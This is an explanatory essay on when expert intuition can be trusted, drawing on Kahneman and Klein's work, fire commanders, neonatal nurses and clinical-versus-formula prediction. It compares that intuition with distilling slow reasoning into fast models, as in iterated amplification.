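# When expert intuition can be trusted, and what this asks of a model trained to copy slower reasoning

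## What is expert intuition, and how does distillation resemble it?

Expert intuition is an experienced person's ability to judge a situation at once, without working through reasons and often without being able to give any afterwards. A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit looks at an infant and senses that it is falling ill before any blood test shows an infection. When a doctor asks how she knows, she may have no answer. A neural network, a computer model that learns from examples, can similarly answer a user's question without giving any reasoning. The doctor and the user both have to decide how far to rely on a conclusion without knowing the reasons for it.

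Psychologists have argued for decades about intuition like the nurse's. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports the results of a several-year effort by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment turned out to be flawed, while Klein had spent much of his looking for ways to help executives rely on it more. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, and they subtitled the article "A Failure to Disagree".

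For networks, the question arises most sharply with distillation, which means training a network to give directly the answers that a slower process produced. The slower process may need many steps and many helpers. The network skips both, so its users see only the answer.

### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein took their definition of skilled intuition from Herbert Simon, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1992 paper *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon imagined a gourmet cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rules and just goes by experience. Simon thought her remark a fair summary of the whole theory. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. A cue in the situation gives the cook access to information in her memory, and that information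 supplies the answer.

People recognise a friend's face without knowing which features they relied on, and they can't describe the face well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. On this view, the nurse has no special faculty. Kahneman and Klein compare her sense that an infant is gravely ill to noticing that a friend looks tired, or to a small child recognising that an animal is a dog and not a cat.

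Simon also thought the process was simple enough to program. His basic unit was the "production", a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if these symptoms are present, bring up this diagnosis." Another production uses the diagnosis to retrieve the prognosis and the usual treatments. A large store of these rules works like an encyclopedia with the cues as its index. Retrieval can be fast because the links between cues and answers were worked out beforehand, either by someone else or through earlier experience.

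Experts use both intuition and analysis. A chess master in a tournament looks ahead through many continuations. When playing several weaker opponents at once, the same master hardly looks ahead and picks moves almost entirely by recognition. Simon judged this rapid play weaker, "but only a little weaker", and concluded that a large part of the master's expertise lies in recognising positions.

Psychologists often call the two ways of working System 1 and System 2. System 1 is automatic, involuntary and nearly effortless, as when someone hears fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone. System 2 is controlled and takes effort; people use it to multiply 17 by 24 or to fill in a tax form. They also use it to check their first impressions, which is why they do this badly while another demanding task occupies them. In these terms, an intuition is a System 1 judgment that comes to mind at once, without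 awareness of the cues or steps behind it. Deliberation is slow, stepwise reasoning, which a person, a group of people or a computer model can do.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) applies the distinction between System 1 and System 2 to computer systems, and warns that the two are metaphors for broad classes of information processing. In its account, System 2 handles new and difficult problems, and its solutions accumulate as examples that System 1 can eventually use to solve such problems with little effort. Reading one's native language becomes a System 1 task this way, but complex arithmetic never does, except in the rare mathematical genius. The account is a summary of theory in a paper that proposes a research direction, so it is more an illustration than a finding, but it very nearly describes distillation. The arithmetic example is also a warning,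 because it means that practice does not turn every kind of slow reasoning into a quick answer.

Whether an intuition is any good depends on more than the mind that has it, and four terms help to say on what:

- A task environment is the situations a judge meets, with the cues they offer and the outcomes that follow. For a fire commander it consists of burning buildings, what one can see and hear of them, and whether they stand or fall.
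- A cue is an observable feature that may indicate what a situation is or what will come of it, such as the colour of an infant's skin.
- Validity is how stably the available cues go together with the outcomes in question. A building about to collapse very probably gives early signs of it, whereas public information is unlikely to foretell the price of a particular stock, because the price would already reflect it.
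- Feedback is what a learner hears or sees about whether a judgment was right. A forecaster who predicted rain for Tuesday finds out on Tuesday.

Validity, in this sense, is a property of the environment. A cleverer stock trader does not raise it.

### Two schools

Klein's school, naturalistic decision making, studies experts at work in fire companies, hospitals, cockpits and control rooms. It grew out of research on chess masters, who by one estimate can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Its best-known idea is the recognition-primed decision, which Klein (2008) explains with the example of a fire commander. The commander matches the fire to a familiar pattern, which brings a typical course of action to mind. He then imagines how that action would play out in this particular building. If it would work he gives the order, if it would almost work he adapts it, and otherwise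 he turns to the next most typical action. He never compares alternatives side by side. Klein describes this as a blend of System 1, which does the matching, and System 2, which does the imagining. Matching alone would be too risky because it sometimes brings up a bad option, and the fire would be out of control before the commander finished a full analysis. The school also recognises that experts make mistakes. Its first conference, in 1989, came a year after the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, a disaster that drew the US Navy into the subject.

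Kahneman's school, heuristics and biases, studies errors of judgment. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that typically replaces a hard question with an easier one. Suppose people are told that Julie, who is about to graduate from university, read fluently at the age of four, and are asked to guess her grade average. Most immediately think of a figure about as impressive as her early reading. They have judged how precocious she was and converted that judgment into a grade, although precocity and grades are only loosely related. Kahneman's scepticism about experts began during his service in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how he would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. He called this the illusion of validity.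 The heuristics and biases school holds that shortcuts deserve less trust than intuitions based on specific experience, though it does not claim that shortcuts always mislead.

The two schools disagree partly because they judge experts by different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually take the best practitioners as the standard, and often rely on colleagues to identify them. Researchers in the other school prefer to compare an expert with a formula that makes the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician can outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula, so the two schools can judge the same person differently and both be right. Distillation raises the same choice of standard, because one can score a network against the process it copies or against the truth, and the two scores can differ.

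### From slow answers to quick ones

Machine-learning researchers use "distillation" fairly loosely. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* uses the word for any training of an initially weaker model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, which costs much less than producing the stronger model did. Expert intuition resembles a narrower case, in which a model that answers at once is trained to imitate a slow process.

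Iterated amplification is a proposal built around that case. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, had in mind tasks that people can neither perform well nor judge well, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. One could train a model to imitate human opinions about transit designs, but those may be far from the best available. One could also train it on how transit systems actually fare, but then each new piece of feedback takes ten years to arrive. Their alternative is to split the question up. What will each design cost? Whom will it serve badly? What might go wrong? The splitting then becomes part of a loop with four steps:

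1. A person, H, receives a question Q. H puts subquestions to copies of the current model, X, and combines their replies into an answer A.
2. A program records the question and the answer.
3. Further training adjusts X so that, given Q alone, it produces A directly, with no subquestions and no help from H.
4. The improved X goes back to work as H's assistant, H can now answer harder questions, and the loop starts again.

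The first step is amplification and the third is distillation. Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the team made up of H and the copies of X. The full record of one run of that team is

$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_k, A_k, A), \qquad A_i = X(Q_i),$$

where each $Q_i$ is a subquestion and each $A_i$ is the reply of a copy of X. What X trains on is only the pair $(Q, A)$. Everything between the first term and the last drops out. (The full transcripts do have a use. A second model, H′, learns from them to predict what H would ask and conclude, and then stands in for H, so that a person need not sit through every question.)

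At the beginning X answers at random, so the copies give H no useful help, and H can answer only questions easy enough to handle alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then break a slightly harder question into easy ones and get sensible replies, and X learns the slightly harder answers too. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same proposal, gives the example of defending a computer network. H might divide that job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. Dividing further eventually produces questions a person can answer, such as whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

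The loop can only make progress if H and several copies of X, working together, do better than one copy alone. The margin can be small, since X could still learn from ten copies that together do 10 per cent better than one. The 2018 experiments used small algorithmic puzzles and put a program in H's place, so they don't show whether people can split up the questions that matter most.

The target is the slower process whose answers the network learns to reproduce, and the student is that network. In iterated amplification, the target is the team $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ and the student is X. A target could also be a panel of specialists or a single model that reasons at length before it answers. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers questions with access to a model M, and describes the scheme as repeatedly training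 M to imitate Amp(M). Because M is part of Amp(M), the target changes every time the student improves.

The student resembles the nurse in more than speed. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may solve the problem in a totally different way from the target, using heuristics that treat the problem as a whole, instead of running through the target's reasoning very fast. For them, the breakdown into subquestions is a way to produce training data. If they are right, the transcript shows how the target reached its answer but not how the student reached the same one. Similarly, the nurse's textbooks may support her hunch without showing how she arrived at it.

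Distillation also differs greatly from expert intuition in the feedback the learner gets. The nurse learned over time which signs mattered by seeing which of the infants she worried about turned out to have an infection. The student in iterated amplification learns from the target's answers, and outcomes in the world may never correct it. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go and is one of the method's closest relatives, also trains a network on the results of a slow search, but the rules of the game determine who has won. Iterated amplification has no such outside measure, and what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H combines the subanswers. The student can therefore go wrong either by copying its target badly or by faithfully copying a mistaken target.

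Kahneman and Klein wrote about human judgment and the simple statistical formulas used as alternatives to it, not about neural networks, so each point of their analysis has to be justified separately before it is applied to a student model and its target. But their question of when to trust a quick answer learned in this way needs almost no rewording.

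## What conditions did Kahneman and Klein agree on?

Kahneman and Klein agreed to trust a professional's intuition when the task environment offers valid cues and the professional has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. These conditions sound like common sense, and the two men credit earlier researchers with much of the idea. They started from opposite positions, so their agreement is easier to judge once we know what each had seen experts do.

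### What Klein had seen

The chess research behind Klein's school began with the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. In the 1940s, he found that grandmasters usually spotted the most promising moves quickly, before calculating, while mediocre players often never considered the best move.

Fire commanders work in a similar way. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years in the fire service, about challenging incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then went back over it and asked about every point where he could have done something else, 156 in all. The officers almost never described the hard choices the interviewers had expected. At 127 of the 156 points, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and done what one normally does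 in it. Officers had compared options side by side in fewer than 12 per cent of cases. They estimated that 132 of the decisions took under a minute, and many didn't feel that they had decided anything.

The interviewers pressed first for rules and comparisons, and asked about other ways of deciding only when an officer could report neither, which made them less likely to hear just what they hoped to hear. However, sorting the decisions into types took a good deal of inference, and the team did not formally check whether two people would have sorted them the same way.

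One rescue illustrates the recognition-primed decision model. A semi-conscious woman had gone over the edge of a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a sign. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which straps on from the front. He imagined his crew turning her over to fit it, saw that this would endanger everyone, and rejected the idea. The next standard device, a strap, had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of a new way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belts firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. These fasten from behind with a single buckle, so he sent for one. He made the decision in less than a minute and never compared two options with each other.

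The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. Only afterwards did the commander realise that a plain rope around her wrists would have been better. It hadn't come to mind because crews no longer thought of ropes as rescue tools. Imagining how an action would play out can help someone reject a bad option, but it can't produce a good one they don't recall.

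The commander compares the cues at the scene, his goals and his understanding of what is causing what with patterns in his memory. A familiar pattern gives him a queue of actions to run through, as he did on the overpass, and lets him predict what should happen next. In another incident, a crew sprayed water on what looked like the center of a house fire, with too little effect. The house was growing very hot and was oddly quiet. Their commander had no idea what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the main fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues attributed it to a mismatch, since the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do in a fire.

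Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decide but did not score whether the decisions were correct, and in some cases they noticed errors of judgment. Their study is therefore good evidence that experienced commanders work by recognition, but much weaker evidence that recognition leads them to good decisions. It also suggests that commanders may rely on recognition less when a situation is unfamiliar. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for about a week and was unlike anything the local crews had known. Recognition accounted for only 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of the 134 elsewhere. The officers deliberated in groups and eventually called in consultants.

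Neonatal nurses who sense an infection early provide better evidence about the cues themselves. In a 1993 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed such nurses about particular infants they remembered and identified a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who reasoned carefully from adult medicine would have misread them. Crandall and a colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for newcomers. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used similar interviews to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborns, and again found that nurses had knowledge missing from the textbooks.

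Others could then learn from a list what had been a hunch nobody could explain. However, Kahneman and Klein don't report how many false alarms the experts raised, so it is hard to say how much better they were than an ordinary worried nurse.

### What Kahneman had seen

When Kahneman assessed officer candidates in the Israeli army, one of the tests they took had been developed by the British Army in the Second World War. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) recalls watching groups of soldiers work on a problem with no appointed leader. According to a profile of Kahneman by the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science-education body, the two psychologists on duty tried to infer who could lead, who was loyal to the leader and who only boasted. The psychologists met the staff of the officer school once a month, and each time they learned that their assessments had predicted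 little.

This episode suggests that feedback alone is not always enough to correct a bad intuition. The psychologists received clear feedback every month, yet the illusion of validity persisted. Part of the explanation may be that they could learn from the statistics only that their method failed, not what to look for instead. Perhaps nothing they could observe on the obstacle course would have been a better guide.

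Kahneman's first experiment with Amos Tversky, in 1969, made him doubt that expertise in statistics protects people from errors of intuition. They asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases a psychological experiment would need. The experts followed their intuition and chose badly, failing to apply rules they knew. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to compute the number instead.

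### The agreement

Kahneman and Klein derive their conditions from Simon's account of intuition as recognition. Someone who recognises a situation must have something in it to go by, and must have learned what that something means. They therefore require that:

- the environment has sufficiently high validity, meaning that stable relationships hold between objectively identifiable cues and later events, or between the cues and the outcomes of possible actions;
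- the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice and through feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

The "or" in the definition of validity lets it cover both the nurses and the fire commanders Klein studied. A nurse mainly needs to predict what will happen to the infant, while a fire commander also needs to predict what will happen if he sends the hose crew in through the front door. "Objectively identifiable" cues are ones that somebody could in principle specify, even if the expert can't.

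Kahneman and Klein call both conditions necessary. If either is missing, they argue, a correct intuition would have to come from luck or magic, "and we do not believe in magic". Someone who spends thirty years in an environment without regularities has no patterns to learn, and a newcomer to even a very regular environment hasn't yet learned its patterns.

Luck is common, and it can look like skill. Suppose 1,000 traders pick shares by tossing coins, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. About 31 of them will beat it five years in a row. Their success won't feel like luck to them, and their clients will see an impressive record. Kahneman and Klein expect such people to develop an illusion of skill, and they find many examples in the financial industry.

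An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. Bridge and poker count as high-validity environments because a skilled player can identify favourable bets, even though many of those bets lose. But uncertainty means that learners need more practice. A poker player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each even-stakes bet has about a 37 per cent chance of being behind after 11 bets, and less than a one in a thousand chance after 1,000. A learner who looks only at the last few hands could easily drop a good habit or keep a bad one.

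The amount of practice needed depends on the skill. One estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, but Kahneman and Klein point out that most skills need far less, and that a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. They also acknowledge that talent matters. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own but could appreciate once someone led them through.

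Kahneman and Klein also write that people with enough talent will eventually develop expert intuition in an environment that provides valid cues and good feedback. This is a stronger claim than saying that these conditions are necessary, and two cases count against a simple reading of it.

In *Expertise*, a chapter of his course notes on decision making, Collins reports a 1991 experiment in which 72 business students played 20 rounds of a game about buying a company. In each round, a student made an offer, the experimenters drew the company's value at random, and the student immediately saw the result of the deal. The best offer was zero, but only 5 of the 72 students worked this out. Collins concludes that expertise may fail to develop even when the conditions for it hold.

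The usual version of this game shows why it is so hard to learn. The company is worth some amount $v$ between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50 per cent more to the buyer. The owner knows $v$ and accepts any offer $b$ of at least $v$. If the owner accepts, then $v$ lies somewhere between 0 and $b$ and averages $b/2$, so the buyer gets something worth $0.75b$ on average and has paid $b$ for it. The expected result of an offer is

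$$\frac{b}{100}\,(0.75\,b - b) = -\frac{b^2}{400},$$

which is a loss for every offer above zero. Yet the buyer makes a profit whenever $v$ exceeds two-thirds of $b$, so one accepted offer in three pays off, whatever the size of the offer. The feedback is perfectly clear about the outcome of a deal and rather murky about whether the offer was sensible. Twenty rounds is also a long way from prolonged practice. The students are better evidence that "rapid and unequivocal" needs careful reading than that the conditions are wrong.

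Baseball scouts are a harder case for the claim that valid cues and long experience eventually produce skill. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, which describes scouts and managers who had ample opportunity to learn how to judge players but often neglected important variables and gave too much weight to things like a player's appearance. If the scouts' opportunities were really as good as Kahneman and Klein say, then valid cues and long experience do not reliably produce skill. One could reply that the scouts' feedback was slow, since a young player takes years to succeed or fail. Kahneman and Klein don't make that reply, and "eventually" is so vague that nearly any counterexample could be dismissed by saying that people needed more time.

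### Professions with and without expertise

The psychologist James Shanteau had already compared professions in this way. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, starts from a disagreement between two groups of researchers. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and thought poorly of them. Those who studied cognition had mostly looked at experts in static domains such as physics and came away impressed. Shanteau argues that the difference in domains explains the difference in conclusions. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists:

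| Evidence on performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good in some activities, poor in others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

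Shanteau looked for features of the work that separated good performers from poor ones. He found predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback, which Kahneman and Klein also rely on. He added that experts judge stable things, such as soil samples, better than changeable ones, such as defendants. Stability can't be essential, though, because test pilots are among his good performers, and firefighters can judge a burning building well even as it changes by the minute.

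Nurses are in the mixed row, among the professions with uneven results, even though they are the model of intuitive skill in Klein's work. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, meaning real skill in some of a profession's tasks and none in others that look similar, and they believe it is the rule. An auditor may be expert on "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much weaker on signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced.

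Whether to trust expert intuition has to be decided judgment by judgment, rather than for doctors or analysts as a group, and experts may not be able to say which of their judgments to trust. Kahneman explains this with the example of a psychotherapist, who gets plenty of feedback on how patients respond within a session and so has reason for some confidence in judging those responses. Feedback on how patients fare years later is late, sparse and ambiguous. But the therapist uses the same knowledge of the patient for both kinds of judgment, so confidence in the short-term ones spreads to the long-term ones.

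Klein had met experts who were better at recognizing the limits of their expertise. Weather forecasters know that people in another location understand the conditions there better than they do, and structural engineers refer some questions to chemical engineers. He thinks they do this because their work has standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. He also considers the ability to notice that a case is strange a mark of genuine expertise. For example, the commander who cleared the house above the basement fire did not know what was happening, but he could tell that it was unusual.

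### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein agree that people can't tell whether an intuition is skilled by how strong it feels, because an answer can feel compelling even when no skill lies behind it. People therefore need to examine the environment before trusting an intuition.

A bat and a ball together cost \$1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Nearly everyone thinks at once of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost \$1.10 and the pair \$1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, then $x + (x + 1) = 1.10$, so $x = 0.05$, or 5 cents. Checking the answer takes a few seconds, but many intelligent people don't do it. Shane Frederick found that about half the students at Harvard, MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90 per cent at somewhat less selective universities.

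Other wrong answers come from swapping a hard question for an easier one, which psychologists call attribute substitution. The guess about the university grades of Julie, the early reader, goes wrong in a way that one can calculate. If reading age and grades correlate at $r$, the best estimate of her grades is

$$\hat z_{\text{grades}} = r \, z_{\text{reading}},$$

where each $z$ counts standard deviations above the average. Suppose Julie read two standard deviations earlier than the average child, and suppose $r$ is 0.3. Her grades should then be only about 0.6 standard deviations above average. People who match the two directly guess two, as though $r$ were 1. They experience no gap where the missing correlation should be.

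Anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just heard, is equally hard to notice. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than \$100,000 go on to give a far higher estimate of the average price than people who are first asked about \$30,000. Kahneman and Klein expect the estimates to differ by about \$35,000, half the gap between the two anchors. The high number makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, while the low one makes them think of Volkswagens. They then average the prices of those cars, and they confidently deny that the first question affected them.

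In each case an answer comes to mind from memory without a record of its source. People tend to be more confident when the information they have is consistent, but it can be very consistent because there is little of it or because it is repetitive. Five colleagues who have all read the same newspaper article will make each other more certain without adding any evidence.

This is compatible with Klein's point that good experts notice anomalies. Practice has taught an expert to compare a fire with other fires, so he can sense when it is behaving strangely. To sense that his own judgment is unreliable, he would have to compare it with other judgments and know which came from skill. Kahneman and Klein see no sign that people, including experts, are good at this. They advise setting aside how reliable a judgment feels and looking at the environment and the judge's history of learning it.

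### What stayed in dispute

The agreement doesn't settle who counts as an expert. If firefighters say that a blaze would not have spread so far under a different captain, naturalistic researchers count the absent captain as an expert. Such a reputation can separate strong practitioners from weak ones who are equally experienced. But Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that some researchers also require reproducible superior performance, and they warn against treating a style of reasoning as the standard. The warning applies to the 1988 study of fire commanders, which used rank and long service in place of measured success. Someone who insists on the stricter standard can accept the two conditions and still doubt that a given group of veterans meets them.

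Kahneman and Klein agree that formulas beat people where validity is low, because a formula can pick up weak regularities and apply them consistently, as studies of clinical prediction suggest. They also agree that machines do better where validity is very high and the main danger is a lapse of attention, as with the automatic trains at airports. Both want people to keep supervising the algorithms, even though operators tend to grow less vigilant once a task is automated. But Kahneman still sees the practical difficulties of introducing a formula as obstacles to overcome, while Klein sees them as reasons to doubt formal methods. Klein also stresses how much must be in place before anyone can build a useful formula.

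Other differences came out when McKinsey Quarterly, a management journal, interviewed them together soon after the article appeared. Klein said that strategic business decisions don't take place in high-validity environments but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier, saying he would trust a surgeon who has performed the same operation many times but trusts intuition much less when a problem is unique or nearly so. Both men were applying the same condition to the same decisions. Their article describes the two ends of the scale, with firefighting near one and share-picking at the other, but doesn't say how much validity is sufficient, which is what managers need to know for most of their decisions.

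Kahneman and Klein disagreed about checklists for a similar reason. Klein likes them for repetitive work such as preparing an aircraft for take-off. In less clear situations, he argued, a checklist can specify what to do if a condition holds, but people need expertise to see whether it does. Kahneman replied that people need checklists most in low-validity situations. His would cover the process of deciding, including whether the information comes from several sources or from one source repeated, and whether the leader's opinion has swayed everyone else's. Such a list might keep people from being overconfident, though it can't make an unpredictable market predictable.

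Their sharpest practical disagreement was about when to use intuition. Kahneman advised executives to postpone it as long as possible, since a number mentioned early in a takeover will act as an anchor. He kept to this advice in *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and with Olivier Sibony, one of the two interviewers. Klein worried that methods for preventing errors also prevent insights. He thought experienced people need a quick first judgment to know which information matters, and that without one they are overwhelmed by the amount of it.

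Part of this dispute is about what "intuition" means. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, reports that his school defines intuition as based on large numbers of patterns. On that definition, a person who hasn't built up such patterns has no intuition to postpone. Kahneman mainly studied the answers that come to people even without them. The distinction matters in practice because an executive can't tell from how an answer feels which kind it is. Perhaps for that reason, Klein told the interviewers never to act on a gut feeling without deliberately evaluating it first. Kahneman was the one who pointed out that under time pressure people have no choice but to follow their intuition.

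### Is the validity condition circular?

It is circular to say that political experts forecast badly because politics is a low-validity environment if the only evidence of low validity is that the experts forecast badly. No result could prove this explanation wrong, and it would be useless for deciding in advance whom to trust.

Kahneman and Klein come close to inferring that an environment has low validity from the failure of experts in it. They note that in Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range predictions, and say that such consistent failure "suggests that the problem is in the environment". Collins similarly treats the lack of evidence for skilled stock-picking as a sign that the stock market has low validity.

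One way out is to measure validity without asking the experts. Kahneman and Klein offer no formula, but it is possible to write down roughly what they mean. Let $c$ stand for the cues that a judge can observe, $y$ for the outcome, and $f$ for any rule that turns cues into predictions. The validity of the environment is then the correlation that the best possible rule would achieve:

$$V = \max_f \, \operatorname{corr}\big(f(c),\, y\big).$$

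Nobody knows the best possible rule, but it must do at least as well as any rule that has been tested on a large set of new cases. If a formula predicts which borrowers will default, using only facts that the loan officer also had, then those facts have some validity, even if the loan officer predicts badly. This finding doesn't depend on any expert's record, so the reasoning isn't circular.

A successful formula shows that validity is at least high enough for that formula to work, but a failed formula doesn't show that validity is low, since a better one might exist. Likewise, when experts fail, that alone shows only that the rules they used didn't work. Kahneman and Klein add a premise that allows a stronger conclusion. They say human learning is normally quite efficient, so people with enough experience and rapid feedback will find any simple and valid cue, unless the feedback misleads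 them. Given that premise, the failure of many well-trained people over many years is evidence that there was no strong, simple cue to find.

The baseball scouts are evidence against the premise, because they had experience and still overlooked variables that mattered. The premise also assumes rapid feedback, and a political expert who forecasts events ten years ahead gets hardly any. Tetlock's experts might have failed because politics is unpredictable or because nobody had the chance to learn how to predict it, and we can't tell from their failure which condition was missing.

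An argument from the structure of the environment would avoid these problems, and the argument about share prices is an example. Share prices soon reflect public information because buyers act on it, so there is reason to expect low validity even before looking at any trader's results. This argument assumes that enough buyers are paying attention and have money to spend, and it doesn't cover private information. But it is Kahneman and Klein's strongest case for calling an environment nearly unpredictable.

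Politics has no such mechanism, because betting on a war doesn't make it less predictable. Kahneman and Klein instead ask us to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone differently, and no observer could have predicted how. This shows that some enormous events depend on accidents too small to observe, but not that every long-range political question does, or how many years ahead a forecast becomes hopeless. Kahneman and Klein therefore go further than their argument supports when they call the task "simply impossible".

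The evidence for high validity is stronger in Klein's professions. Fire weakens a structure before it falls, and an infection changes an infant's body before the crisis, so there are physical reasons to expect early signs. Researchers also recorded the cues nurses used and confirmed them at a second hospital. The validity condition is therefore most useful for supporting trust in an intuition. When an intuition fails it, we should usually conclude only that nobody has yet shown the environment to be predictable.

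### Do fire commanders get enough practice?

Large fires are rare, and a commander can be in charge of only one at a time. *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground* (Krasuski, 2015) reports that the most experienced commander in Warsaw had 1,256 hours of command, with feedback of middling quality. Krasuski writes that skilled intuition takes tens of thousands of hours with high-quality feedback. If so, fire command, the profession Klein's model came from, does not meet one of the conditions Klein agreed to.

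Kahneman and Klein don't require tens of thousands of hours, though Krasuski attributes that figure to them. They mention 10,000 hours for chess masters and add that most skills need less. Hours are probably the wrong unit anyway, since recognition depends on the number and variety of cases. In the incidents that Klein and colleagues collected, the typical fire took two hours to contain. At that rate, 1,256 hours comes to more than 600 fires, and routine ones presumably take less time. Officers also spend years fighting fires under someone else's command before they take charge, and they can learn what a failing roof is like during those years.

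Kahneman and Klein reply that the experienced commander has been through numerous fires "and probably imagined many more" over years of thinking and talking about the work. "Probably" indicates that they are guessing, but Klein's interviews contain one case in which a commander got an idea from such talk. He found an unconscious driver trapped in a car whose roof supports had snapped. His crew were calling for the hydraulic cutter, the standard tool, but he hesitated because he had once discussed lifting a victim out of a car instead. He pictured the whole operation at least twice, ordered the crew to push the roof aside, and got the driver out.

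Still, a commander can learn more from a colleague's story about a real fire than from imagining one, because the story includes what actually happened to the building. In an imagined fire, the outcome comes from his own beliefs about how fires behave. If he wrongly believes that a certain floor will hold, it will hold every time he imagines it. Imagining fires lets him rehearse what he knows and prepare options like the one with the car roof, but it gives him no feedback.

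Stories can't teach every cue. Klein and colleagues describe a commander who climbed onto a factory roof, felt that it was spongy, and ordered his men off because the fire was right underneath. Every roof can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters, and no description conveys the difference, so he had to have walked on both spongy and solid roofs. The nurses' cues, in contrast, could be described, and they went into a training programme. How far shared experience can replace command hours depends on how much of the skill can be described, and nobody seems to have measured that for firefighting.

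The quality of the feedback may matter more than the hours of experience. A commander gets quick, clear feedback on where a fire is. If his water is reaching the heart of it, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds, and if it doesn't, he knows he has misjudged the location. But when he sends a crew in through the front and the house burns down anyway, he never finds out whether an attack from the back would have saved it. The rescuer on the overpass learned that the belt was too big only because it slipped, and he worked out the better option later, on his own. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a veteran's sense of what a fire is doing deserves more trust than his sense that he chose the best way to fight it.

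## How well do experts predict patients' outcomes and political events?

Researchers have compared clinicians with formulas since at least 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Burgess of 3,000 offenders released on parole. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as the crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, and counted the facts that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would succeed. They did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided, while the count gave an answer for everyone. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison of this kind.

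Researchers call a prediction "clinical" if a person combines the information informally, and "mechanical" if an equation, a table or a count combines it, so that the same facts always produce the same answer. Some clinical predictions follow long thought or a case conference, where colleagues discuss the patient. Comparisons between clinical and mechanical predictions therefore test human judgment in general, including deliberation.

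### Clinicians against formulas

In a 1941 study by Wittman, psychiatrists predicted patients' outcomes poorly even after deliberating. At a diagnostic conference before treatment began, they forecast how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman made the same forecasts with a 30-item scale, weighting each item by its importance in earlier studies. The percentages below are the shares of patients in each group whose outcome each method predicted correctly.

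| Outcome of treatment | Psychiatrists right | Scale right | Patients in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |

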